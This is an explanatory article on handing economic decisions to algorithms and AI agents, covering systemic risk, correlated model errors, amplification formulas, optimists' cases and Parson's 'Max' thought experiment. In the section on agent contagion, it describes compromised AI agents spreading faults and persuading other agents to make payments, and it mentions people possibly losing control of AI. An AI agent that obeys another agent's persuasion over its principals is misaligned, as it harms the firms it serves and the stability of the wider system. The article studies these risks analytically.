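# Algorithmic Management of the Economy: Systemic Risk, Benefits and Limits on Dependence

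## What it means to hand economic decisions to algorithms

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, or strongly steers, decisions such as which shares to buy, whom to lend to, what price to charge or which benefit claims to pay. Some of these systems are decades old and follow a few simple rules. Others learn from data, and the newest can carry out a long chain of actions without a person approving each step. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025) lists credit assessment, order execution and the analysis behind bank supervision as work that once relied on human judgment and that algorithms increasingly shape or perform.

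Handing economic decisions to algorithms can save money and prevent human mistakes. It can also leave many institutions dependent on the same few models and suppliers, so that one fault affects all of them at once. Economists, regulators and AI researchers disagree about whether such a fault could cause something worse than an ordinary financial crisis, and about how much of the benefit would be worth giving up to prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where automation started early.

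### From a fixed rule to an AI agent

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy a million shares in one company. A single order that large would push up the price, so the fund uses a program that splits the order into small pieces and places them through the day. An algorithm is a set of instructions for calculating an answer. This one contains no AI, and it does the same thing whenever it is given the same order and market data.

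The pieces should be largest when the market is busiest, so the fund has to forecast how busy it will be. For this it adds machine learning, software that infers statistical patterns from past data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that drafts standards for wholesale markets, describes a nearly identical case in *AI in Trading* (2026). A learned model predicts prices and volumes, while ordinary code still splits and schedules the order. A bad forecast costs the fund some money, but it cannot make the program buy the wrong company.

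Next the fund's analysts start using a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text, to summarize company accounts and central bank statements. The LLM is helping with research, and an analyst can still catch a bad summary. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board, notes that an LLM, unlike older software, can give different answers to the same question at different times.

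When analysts ask a model what to buy and a manager signs off on each purchase, the model's output is advice. A manager who approves every suggestion, however, has effectively delegated the decision. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew their advice came from an AI followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests.

Finally, the fund lets the software trade as an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on LLMs. The fund gives the agent an account and a target, and the agent reads the news, picks shares, places orders, checks the results and adjusts. No person chooses the individual trades. The fund can still set fixed limits, such as a maximum order size or a range of acceptable prices, and keep a kill switch that shuts the system off on command.

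The fund delegated the *execution* of trades at the very start, when it had no AI, and the *decision* to buy only at the end. World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn’t taken over the financial markets. Yet* (2019) criticizes people for constantly confusing the two, and this confusion matters a good deal for the statistics.

### Three things called concentration

Critics of dependence on AI often say that it concentrates risk, and the word covers three different conditions.

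**Control by one algorithm** means a single system runs a whole function. If one program decides every unemployment claim in a country, every claimant is exposed to its faults, even if no other agency uses a similar program.

**Model monoculture** means that many institutions rely on the same or very similar models. Suppose the pension fund and forty rivals each run a trading agent on their own computers, but all the agents derive from one LLM. The agents may make correlated errors, which are mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same cases and in the same direction. All forty-one funds might then sell shares in the same sound company on the same morning. Many writers would call this herding, but the agents could sell together without observing one another, and herding strictly means following others while setting aside one's own information.

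**Supplier concentration** means that many institutions depend on the same few companies for models, computing or data. Funds with opposite strategies would all stop trading if they rented computers from the same cloud provider and it went down. That would be a common shock, an event that hits many institutions at once because they depend on the same thing.

The best data available are on which suppliers firms use. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 76% of surveyed finance firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, while the top three cloud providers served more than 80%. Many firms evidently use several model suppliers, which gives some protection if they can switch between them. But these figures cannot establish a monoculture in decisions, because two banks can give the same model different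 data and instructions and get quite different lending decisions. A monoculture can also arise without AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that four vendors already hold more than half of the market for financial risk management software.

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that trading models can react together because they read the same news and social media feeds. A single false story could therefore move them all, even if the models and their suppliers are unrelated.

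These conditions need different remedies. A contract with a second cloud provider helps in an outage but does not correct a blind spot shared by forty-one agents.

### Systemic risk, crisis and catastrophe

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until a whole system, such as finance, stops doing its job. Cecchetti and colleagues trace it to five sources, none of which requires a computer:

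- **Liquidity mismatch:** a bank has lent its depositors' money out as thirty-year mortgages, and the depositors all want cash on the same morning.
- **Common exposure:** a hundred lenders hold mortgages in one region when house prices there collapse.
- **Interconnection:** one bank cannot repay a second, which then cannot repay a third.
- **Lack of substitutes:** a card network fails and shops have no other way to take payment that afternoon.
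- **Leverage:** an investor with $10 of its own and $90 of borrowed money loses everything when prices fall by 10%, and its forced sales push prices down further.

Cecchetti and colleagues argue that features of AI can worsen all five. Several of the examples also involve endogenous risk, meaning risk that participants create through their own reactions to events and to one another. For example, depositors who run because they expect others to run can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

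Failures differ greatly in size. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US stock index futures plunged and recovered within minutes. Cecchetti and colleagues judge that such episodes have so far done limited damage, with prices soon returning to their earlier levels. The global financial crisis of 2008 was far worse. Large banks failed, millions of people lost their jobs, and some countries took years to recover, though most economies eventually grew past their earlier peak.

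In this dispute, a catastrophe is a loss that is far larger than that of an ordinary financial crisis or that nobody can reverse. A failure of payments and credit across many countries would qualify by size alone if it lasted long enough to stop food and medicine from moving. An irreversible loss could develop less visibly. Cecchetti and colleagues raise the possibility that people could become so reliant on future AI that they can no longer do the work themselves. Society would then have lost its fallback, meaning the people, procedures or separate systems that can keep a service going when the main system fails. The boundary between a terrible crisis and a catastrophe is blurry, and there is no agreed monetary threshold.

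### What makes a system closed

A closed system is a task with fixed rules, a clear goal, plentiful data and surroundings that do not react to the decisions made. Looking for a fracture on an X-ray comes close. The bone is either broken or not, hospitals hold huge numbers of past images, and the software's result does not change the bone.

The pension fund's order-splitting program works on a fairly closed problem, at least while its orders are small relative to the market. Choosing what the fund should own is a much more open problem. The trustees may disagree about how much risk to take, governments change the rules, and prices respond to the fund's own purchases and to its rivals' guesses about them. Mistakes also do the most damage in tail events, which are extreme and so rare that past records hold few or no examples of them.

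Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to be accurate and consistent when it has precise objectives, but consider its performance on larger, less well-defined tasks unclear. They wrote that in late 2025, and models have improved considerably since, but better models do not make an open-ended problem well defined. A very capable trading agent still moves the prices it is trying to predict, especially when other capable agents are trading against it.

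### How much firms have delegated so far

Ordinary trading algorithms have handled a large part of stock market volume for years. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), claims that *machine learning* drives 60–70% of equity trading in the United States and other major markets. It credits the claim to Foucault and colleagues.

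Similar figures have appeared before. A thesis, *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023), puts algorithmic trading of every kind at 60–73% of US and European equity trading in 2020, up from 15% in 2003. Studies in 2009 gave the same range for the share of US volume from high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. That share had dropped to roughly half by 2012. Much the same range has therefore been given for three different things over seventeen years. The 60–70% figure is most likely a rough estimate for algorithmic trading as a whole, with machine learning used in some unknown part of it.

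That part may be large. The AFM found in 2023 that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. Its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* treats algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading and trading based on machine learning as separate categories. But people could disagree about whether the pension fund's program, which feeds one learned forecast into a set of fixed rules, is "based on machine learning".

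Trading volume is also a poor measure of who decides. The World Economic Forum's 2019 article put the assets of "quant" funds, where machines make some of the investment decisions, at $932 billion, or 1.3% of the global equity market open to investors. That figure is old, but the share was tiny at a time when algorithms already executed much of the trading. In the narrower category of trading by funds and other investing institutions, algorithms and smart order routers, which choose the venue for each order, accounted for 43% in the 2025 financial year, according to Markets Media's *US equities trading revenues jumped in 2025*.

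In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 352 finance firms, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, 52% reported "active adoption" of agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. This is popularly quoted as the share of finance firms that use AI agents. The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), more fairly describes them as "experimenting with" agents. The firms volunteered and rated themselves, and the Centre warns that those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure. But adoption has presumably risen since January, so the true share in December 2026 could be above or below 52%.

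The survey also counts firms rather than decisions, so a small start-up testing an agent on its invoices counts as much as a global bank. For AI of all types, the most common use was automating internal processes, at 79% of firms, compared with 54% for modeling credit risk. Both figures include pilots.

Firms remain more cautious about using AI in trading itself. FMSB reported in February 2026 that firms mostly use AI as an input to larger trading systems, that people supervise those systems and can intervene, and that it knew of no direct trading by generative AI (AI that produces new content such as text, including LLMs). Breeden (2026), citing FMSB in the June Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, says that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. FMSB relied on discussions with its own members, who have an interest in appearing well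 controlled, but the AFM also concluded in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread. According to Breeden, shopping is at a similar stage, with agents mostly making recommendations and people still making the payments.

Much of the industry uses algorithms to execute trades, and many firms use AI for research and advice, but few appear to have given an AI agent control of an account. Breeden warns that this could change quickly.

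### The three positions

One view is that dependence on shared models and suppliers makes the whole economy so fragile that a single fault or shared mistake could cause a catastrophe. A rival view is that algorithms would run much of the economy better than people do, since human error, panic and self-interest already cause crises and everyday waste. A third view is that algorithms should decide closed problems and people should keep the decisions on open ones.

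## The case that shared algorithms make the whole economy fragile

People who make this case worry that the economy becomes fragile when many firms hand similar decisions to similar software, even if the software is good. In the earlier example, each of the forty-one pension funds could earn more with a trading agent than without one, while the market they shared became more dangerous.

The worry predates trading by LLMs. In 2020, Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's LLMs, could make markets less stable by making firms' reactions more alike. Cecchetti and colleagues, who cite them, note that others expect the opposite, because people process information badly and software might make prices more accurate. They reply that this would happen only in perfect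 markets, but that reply seems too quick, because software could improve an imperfect market too.

### Eleven features of AI, five sources of trouble

Cecchetti and colleagues make the broadest case. They list eleven features of today's AI and work out which of their five sources of systemic risk each feature makes worse. The table is based on the reasons they give in their text.

| Feature of AI | Liquidity mismatch | Common exposure | Inter-connection | Lack of substitutes | Leverage | Main reason |
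|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Risks build up unnoticed until a crisis |
| Few suppliers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | Each supplier becomes a hub, and leaving it is expensive |
| Similar models* | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | Firms take similar positions and react alike to news |
| Excessive trust | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | Users follow the output blindly, then abandon it after an error |
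| Speed | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Reactions spread before anyone can stop them |
| Opacity and concealment | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | Firms can hide their exposures from one another |
| Malicious use | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | Manipulators can steer many users into one position |
| False but plausible output | ✓ | ✓ | | | | Many firms act on the same wrong information |
| Reliance on past data | ✓ | ✓ | | | | Firms underestimate rare losses and take too much risk |
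| Untested legal status | | | | ✓ | | A court ruling could disable one of a few suppliers |
| Inscrutability | ✓ | | | | | A surprising output can set off a run |

*Cecchetti and colleagues count a fourth source for similar models, which their explanation does not identify.

Difficulty of monitoring is the only feature that worsens all five. A bank's AI system might gradually shift it into long-term loans funded by deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. If neither the managers nor the supervisor fully understood the system, the mismatch would grow unnoticed. When the news came out, depositors would rush to withdraw their money, and if the bank had borrowed heavily, even modest losses could bankrupt it. Other banks may have lent to its clients, or to its clients' clients, without realizing that they depended on the same loans. A regulator may learn only during the crisis that half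 the country's banks have no replacement for a software company that has just failed.

All of these risks could exist without AI. Poor monitoring removes the chance to act early, and much financial regulation relies on early action.

Concentration among suppliers is another risk. Developing an LLM costs so much that new suppliers find it hard to enter the market, and leaving a troubled supplier is expensive for a bank. Suppliers' own goals and appetite for risk may also be built into the products that banks use.

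Cecchetti and colleagues summarize research in which people start out more skeptical of algorithms than of human advisers, come to trust them blindly, and then give up on them faster than on human advisers after seeing a mistake. If a thousand firms relied on the same model, they could therefore all abandon it within days and sell whatever they had bought on its advice.

The insurer AIG built up exposures across the financial system that even its trading partners could not fully see. When it got into difficulty in 2008, they rushed to close their positions. AI could make it easier for other firms to hide such exposures.

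The executive summary presents the eleven features in order of importance, but the order seems to reflect mainly how many sources each one is linked to. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues focus on the top five and judge that adjusting existing rules will probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient.

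They come closest to one when they suggest that people could later lose control of AI or become completely reliant on it. Either would worsen every source except leverage. They also point out that AI blurs the line between finance and the rest of the economy. A fault in an AI system that runs a power grid or a telephone network could stop payments and trading, and so start a financial crisis.

Estimating how large a crisis would be requires a quantitative account of its mechanism, which a list of this kind does not provide.

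### Why shared errors do not average out

The mistakes of many decision-makers cancel out only to the extent that they are unrelated. If one fund pays too much for a share and another pays too little, the price may end up about right. This cancelling is why people often assume that many decision-makers are safer than one.

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely its errors scatter. Any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. To find the variance of the *average* error, add up the N individual variances and the N(N − 1) terms for pairs of agents, each worth ρσ², then divide by N²:

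variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero. It does nothing to the second, ρσ², which is a floor.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's trade that the gap between the market price and the true value could not explain. The variance of this leftover part was 0.021 for a single model, with a floor of 0.010 for a very large group, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

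| Number of agents | Variance if errors were unrelated (ρ = 0) | Variance with ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |

Going from one agent to ten removes nearly half the variance, but increasing the number to a thousand removes almost no more. The variance cannot fall below that of 1/ρ independent agents, or about two agents here. A regulator who counted a thousand separate trading agents would therefore be looking at roughly the diversity of two independent ones.

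This is a strong objection to the idea that a market with many AI traders must be diverse, but it has two limits. First, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, the leftover part of a trade is not always an error, since the model may have had a good reason for it. Second, agreement among traders can help. In their simulated market, LLM traders brought prices closer to true value when their information was accurate, but pushed prices away from it when every agent received the same misleading commentary.

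The other limit is that, under the formula, the average error would be no larger than a single agent's error even if ρ were 1. Correlation removes the protection of having many agents, but some other mechanism is needed to turn a small error into a large one.

### How a shock can feed on itself

Suppose bad news justifies a 1% fall in share prices. Some funds have instructions to sell when prices fall, and their selling pushes prices down by a further fraction k of the first fall. That second fall triggers more selling, which adds k², and so on. The total is

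1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5, the 1% fall becomes 2%. With k = 0.9 it becomes 10%. The formula is very sensitive at the upper end: raising k from 0.5 to 0.55 barely matters, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10% to 20%. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until something outside the formula intervenes, such as a trading halt, a central bank, or investors who think the shares have become cheap.

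Meng and Chen (2026), in a paper whose main title is also *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a model of a market around this multiplier. Their version of k is a combination of four quantities:

k = (share of investors using AI × correlation of their signals × feedback) ÷ price impact

"Feedback" here means that prices change what they are supposed to measure. When a company's shares fall, lenders may charge it more, its collateral is worth less, and its real prospects get worse. The AI systems then retrain on data that include the damage, and their next predictions are even more pessimistic. "Price impact" is how far an order of a given size moves the price.

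If the AI systems' signals are uncorrelated, the model has no shared error to amplify. If feedback is zero, k is zero and the multiplier is 1, however many investors use the same AI. Correlated trading would then make prices more volatile without magnifying losses. Meng and Chen also include the loss of human skill. Fund managers who rely on AI get worse at judging companies themselves, so a market that has moved to near-universal AI use does not move back when the original pressure to adopt it ends.

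Their estimates are much lower than the dramatic examples. They put AI use at about 0.70, signal correlation at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, and arrive at a k of 0.15 to 0.35. That gives a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54, so extreme losses would be 18–54% larger than in a market without AI traders. That would matter a lot to a bank deciding how much capital to hold, but it is far less than a tenfold increase.

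The whole argument depends on the feedback estimate, which is its weakest part. Meng and Chen infer it from how slowly the gap between share prices and estimated company value closes, but they concede that the gap could also persist because investors are sensibly taking time to learn. The price impact term is also a problem. Because they divide by it, amplification is greatest where orders move prices least. Traders would ordinarily call such a market deep and resilient, yet Meng and Chen describe a falling price impact as a loss of depth. I put little weight on their claim that the danger accelerates as more firms adopt AI, since it depends on this step.

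Meng and Chen's evidence from real portfolios is suggestive. Using the holdings that large US investment managers must disclose, they find that average similarity between portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the following six years, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. A few giant technology companies came to dominate the US market in the same period, which could explain part of this. Meng and Chen control for such companies in other tests, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other explanation.

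### Why a crisis could come faster

A single value of k may not describe a crisis well, because firms behave differently on different days. In *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides that draw on his work with Andreas Uthemann, Danielsson (2026) argues that a bank pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day, when it may do things that would be foolish on any other.

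Suppose forty banks hold the same bond, worth 100, and each must decide whether to keep or sell it. If they all keep it, its price recovers. If most of them sell, the first to sell get 95 and the last get 70. A bank that expects the others to keep the bond should keep it too, and one that expects them to sell should try to sell first. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. This risk is endogenous because the banks' own selling can cause the losses, even if the bond was sound.

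Human treasurers take hours to decide whether to pull money out of a market, and they disagree. Danielsson notes that the treasury departments that manage cash for banks are already among the banks' largest users of AI. Software can react to a price move within seconds, and firms can withdraw their money within minutes or hours, while an official response typically takes days or weeks. A central bank that once had a weekend to arrange a rescue during a run might have only a few hours.

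The systems could act together without communicating. When one withdraws money from a market, prices move, and the others treat the move as information and withdraw too. If they keep learning from the results, they in effect train one another through market prices, possibly without any supervisor noticing. Danielsson accepts that such systems could also calm a market by staying in it, or by buying while others are nervous, and he expects them to absorb shocks that are not too serious.

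Danielsson argues that shared models make it more likely that all the systems will run, because they interpret the same signals in the same way. Similarity alone does not establish this, since forty identical systems could just as easily all stay. The argument also needs a reason for them to run together, and Danielsson offers one for why they might misjudge a crisis. Firms learn to trust AI in ordinary times, when data are plentiful. Severe crises are rare, so the systems are least reliable when the most depends on them. He calls this wrong-way risk.

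Supervisors may not be able to correct the mistake. Most cannot afford to build their own frontier models, so Danielsson expects them to use much the same ones as the banks. Supervisors would then overlook any danger that the banks' models failed to detect, and their agreement with the banks would look like evidence that both were right.

The damage a shock does also depends on when it hits. Firms and authorities contain most cyberattacks, and each success makes the next attack of that size look manageable. But an attack that delays payments, a nuisance when markets are calm, could have made a bank look as if it had failed in March 2020, when investors everywhere were scrambling for cash. A hostile government could wait for a similar crisis or try to create one.

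Danielsson explains how a crisis could be quicker and deeper even if no AI system is unusually stupid or malicious. However, Danielsson argues from incentives and does not estimate how much deeper the crisis would be.

### When one fault reaches every agent

The problems described so far start with news or a change of mood, but Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a fault in the AI itself. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They imagine many agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies adapt for different jobs. A bad update to the model, or a successful attack on it, would be a common shock to all of them.

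Their first result restates the problem of shared errors for extreme events. In their illustration, a common shock strikes in 3% of periods and does 1 unit of harm to the average agent. Ordinary, unrelated mistakes add 0.15 units in every period, so average harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The shock is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so average harm in those periods is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than four times as high. Adding more agents does not reduce this figure. Without the common shock, the worst periods for a very large group would be hardly worse than the average period.

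The second result concerns contagion, in which one compromised agent compromises others through shared passwords, tools or files. As in an epidemic, the spread depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent affects. This ratio is the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that a fault passes along a connection. Outbreaks die out when the ratio is below 1, but above 1 they can reach a large share of the population: 31% at a ratio of 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and about 80% at 2. A small increase in the ratio near 1 can therefore turn a minor local problem into a general failure.

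Trouble can also spread through the messages agents read from one another. A compromised agent can ask a healthy one to make a payment, giving a plausible reason. Nagaraj and Lee show that a system with a seemingly safe ratio of 0.8 for technical faults could cross the threshold if persuasion added another 0.4. The two ratios can be added together only if a persuaded agent can then spread the trouble by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the outbreak in this example would die out.

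They also find that agents can create a shared risk without sharing a model. If every agent runs on different software but copies its peers to some degree λ, the copying has a multiplier of 1/(1 − λ), the same form as before. If λ rises from 0.1 in calm periods to 0.6 under stress, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 2.5 for every agent at once. Using different models would not prevent this. But Nagaraj and Lee call the rise under stress a conjecture, and the herding experiment they cite is mildly reassuring. In it, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that LLMs followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Nobody had yet repeated the experiment under stress.

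Nagaraj and Lee's result on irreversible harm is the most relevant to catastrophe. They argue that detecting such harm afterwards cannot reduce it, and that the only ways to reduce it are to remove the agent's ability to take the harmful action or to lower the share of agents exposed to the common fault. In their illustration, worst-case harm is 0.30 when every agent is exposed, even with more thorough reviews afterwards, and about 0.16 when half are.

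This result about monitoring follows from an assumption. In the model, reviews happen only after the irreversible action, so they cannot affect it, and the simulation confirms the arithmetic. A check that holds a large transfer before the money leaves would count as prevention by the paper's definitions. The model does not address the practical question of how many dangerous actions firms can delay long enough to check.

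Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge other limits. They chose all their numbers to illustrate the structure and estimated none from real systems. Their contagion result assumes random connections between agents, and the exact threshold would differ in a real network. The probability of a common shock may be impossible to estimate well, because the whole historical record might contain one such event or none. They add that no one can tell from overall loss figures whether a shared fault, contagion or copying caused the losses.

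### What a catastrophe would require

For these mechanisms to produce a catastrophe, errors would have to be highly correlated in a rare emergency. The correlation of 0.48 comes from short trading scenarios, and it could be higher or lower when a whole market is collapsing. Whether AI systems share mistakes in lending, payments and other work has to be tested with data, and the models only assume an answer. Even perfectly correlated errors would not cause a catastrophe without amplification, as the variance formula implies.

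To cause a catastrophe, the amplification would have to be far stronger than anyone has measured. If every investor used AI and all their signals were identical, while the other quantities in Meng and Chen's formula stayed the same, their range for k would rise from 0.15–0.35 to roughly 0.36–0.83, and the multiplier would rise to between 1.6 and 6. The top of that range is alarming, but it requires a complete monoculture and the least favorable estimate of every other quantity. In their simulations, the largest fall in prices grew from 14% with few, fairly dissimilar AI traders to 40% with many similar ones. US shares fell further in 2007–09, losing more than half their value, in a crisis that was terrible but not a catastrophe in the sense used here.

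The best reply is that k could jump in an emergency. If firms switch from seeking profit to seeking survival, as Danielsson argues, estimates based mostly on ordinary quarters will be too low. This is plausible, so a moderate estimate of k should not be very reassuring. There is also almost no data on k in emergencies, when its value matters most.

Finally, the damage would have to last. Falling prices and unpaid debts can ruin people, but governments and central banks can replace lost money, and Nagaraj and Lee themselves treat most monetary losses as reversible in principle. A lasting loss of human skill is harder to repair. In Meng and Chen's simulations, the market takes about eight years to slide into heavy dependence on AI and more than fifteen to return, so recovery is slow and costly but does happen. The simulated rate of skill loss comes from general research on memory and automation,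 including studies of airline pilots, and nobody has measured it among fund managers.

A failure of payment systems could lead to catastrophe more directly. Central banks fight a crisis by lending money, which has to pass through payment and settlement systems. Danielsson warns that if an attack or a shared fault disabled those systems during a run, the loans might not reach the banks that needed them. Shops, hospitals and food suppliers would then struggle to make payments as well as to get credit. The harm would depend mostly on how long the outage lasted and whether payments could be made another way. Meng and Chen's model contains a single financial asset and no payment system, and Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are only illustrative, so neither paper gives a real estimate of how long such an outage would last.

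## The case that algorithms would run an economy better than people do

People caused the financial crisis of 2008. Bankers, investors and regulators misjudged the same mortgages, and then many of them panicked at the same time. Optimists therefore compare algorithms with real, fallible decision-makers and expect the algorithms to do better quite often.

Proponents make a modest case, in which banks, firms and central banks stay in charge and get better tools, and an ambitious one, in which AI plans or steers the economy itself.

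### Better decisions inside a market economy

A loan officer who has just seen a big borrower default may reject an applicant she would have accepted a week earlier. Conventional software with fixed settings would treat the applicant the same way in both weeks, although LLMs are less consistent. Software can also take in far more information than people can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite an estimate that people consciously process as little as 60 bits per second, while the models of 2025 could read hundreds of pages in one pass. In Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, LLMs stuck to their own information more often than finance professionals did.

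Detecting card fraud suits these strengths well. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) describes a bank giving software millions of past transactions, marked as fraudulent or legitimate, with details such as the shop's location, the time, the price and the card's use over the previous 24 hours. The software works out which combinations of details indicate fraud, so nobody has to choose them in advance. Fernández-Villaverde is skeptical of AI planning, but he considers this use of AI to be extremely successful in many cases.

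The bank has to count false alarms as well as frauds to know what the system is worth. Suppose 1,000 out of a million transactions are fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the honest ones. It stops 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so only about one in twelve blocked payments is a fraud. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half. Customers quickly report both missed frauds and wrongly blocked payments, which lets the bank measure these rates and keep improving them.

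Early warnings of financial crises are harder to check. Fernández-Villaverde thinks there is probably enough data to improve on existing warning systems. But a country may have only one or two severe crises in a generation, so a system that would have predicted the last one may have done so by chance. A public warning can also change the outcome. Banks might reduce their risks, making a correct warning look like a false alarm, or depositors might rush to withdraw their money and cause the predicted crisis.

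Central bankers describe the benefits of AI in more general terms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects AI to be a "force multiplier" for finance and credits it with making banks of all sizes faster and more efficient. Her most concrete example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security weaknesses in software. Banks can use it to repair their own systems, but attackers could also use it to break into them.

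Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, argues in *AI and Central Banking* that central banks should adopt AI faster in their own work. He reports that the Fed uses generative AI for writing, coding and research. He is most excited about using it to modernize old software. It translates outdated code, writes tests and speeds up the move to cloud computing, and he says the work is now faster and better. Neither speech gives a figure for the gains, and Barr acknowledges that some large companies had not yet seen any effect on their profits.

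### From Lange's planning board to Max

The ambitious version of this case began as an argument about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently. If the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no real prices, and planners could not tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a bridge or in tractors.

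The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel, for example, then raise it if factories ordered more than the mills could make or lower it if unsold steel piled up. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that no board could gather the knowledge it needed, because millions of people each hold a small part of it and conditions change constantly. Lange's final reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the problem easy.

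The law professor Parson (2020), in *Max*, considers that exchange impossible to settle because each side was guessing about future technology. He avoids the guessing by imagining an AI called Max with unlimited computing power and asking what could still go wrong. In his thought experiment, goods remain scarce, people choose what to consume, some still work, and firms still exist. He compares three designs.

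| Design | What Max sets | What firms still decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity Max | Each firm's supplies and output quota | How to meet the quota | Managers can cut quality or divert supplies |
| Price Max | Every price | What to make and how | Max has to collect everything that a market would reveal |
| Pigovian Max | A tax or subsidy on each sale | What to make, and the price before the adjustment | Buyers and sellers may manipulate the initial price |

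Parson favors the last design, which is named after Arthur Pigou, an economist who proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders. Suppose a mill cannot sell a tonne of steel for less than $800, a builder values it at $850, and making it does $100 of harm to other people. Before the two commit to the sale, Max shows them a $100 tax. The sale falls through, as it should, because it would have gained the two of them $50 in total while doing $100 of harm to others. Max would pay a subsidy on a vaccination that also protects the patient's neighbors.

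Max could also collect taxes without discouraging trade. If a buyer would pay up to $50 for a lamp and the seller would accept $30, Max could take $10 and both would still want to trade. An ordinary sales tax stops some worthwhile sales because the government doesn't know how much each side would gain. Max could use the same information to remove monopoly profits or to give poorer buyers a lower price.

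Parson also worries that a government that let Max tax managers for making their employees miserable might go on to tax people for being grumpy or having unpopular religious beliefs. Since Max could set terms for each person individually, whoever influenced its goals could punish almost anyone through wages and prices.

Human Progress, a pro-market website, objects that schemes like Max ignore how property, prices and profit create the information an economy needs. The objection is strongest against Price Max, since Pigovian Max starts from prices buyers and sellers have already agreed on. But Parson concedes that people who expect an adjustment may bargain less hard or manipulate the initial price. Max might then have to calculate some market prices itself, which would lose part of the advantage of leaving them to the market.

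### How software learned to set interest rates

Nobody has built Max, but researchers have let software learn individual policies in simulated economies. *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021) did this for US interest rates. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually comes to favor the actions that score well.

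1. **Build an economy.** Hinterlang and Tänzer used 80 quarters of US data, from mid-1987 to mid-2007, to estimate one equation for inflation and one for the output gap, which is how far production is above or below its sustainable level. They made a linear version and a version with small neural networks, which can represent more complicated relationships. The neural networks reduced the average squared error by 25%.
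2. **Set a goal.** The central bank's loss each quarter is ½(inflation − 2)² + ½(output gap)², with both measured in percent. Inflation of 3% with output 1% below its sustainable level gives a loss of 1, while inflation of 4% with no output gap gives a loss of 2. Misses of more than two percentage points carry a heavy extra penalty.
3. **Practice.** The software observes inflation and the output gap but not the equations behind them. It chooses an interest rate of zero or above, random shocks hit the economy, and the next quarter's loss follows. One neural network learns to predict the long-run result of each choice, and a second uses those predictions to improve the interest-rate rule. Each round of training has 500 practice runs of up to 50 quarters.
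4. **Replay history.** Hinterlang and Tänzer estimated how inflation and output would have moved under the learned rules, and compared this with the actual record and with standard interest-rate formulas.

The learned rules did better than both. In the neural-network economy, linear rules cut the central bank's loss by over 35%, and more flexible rules by over 43%.

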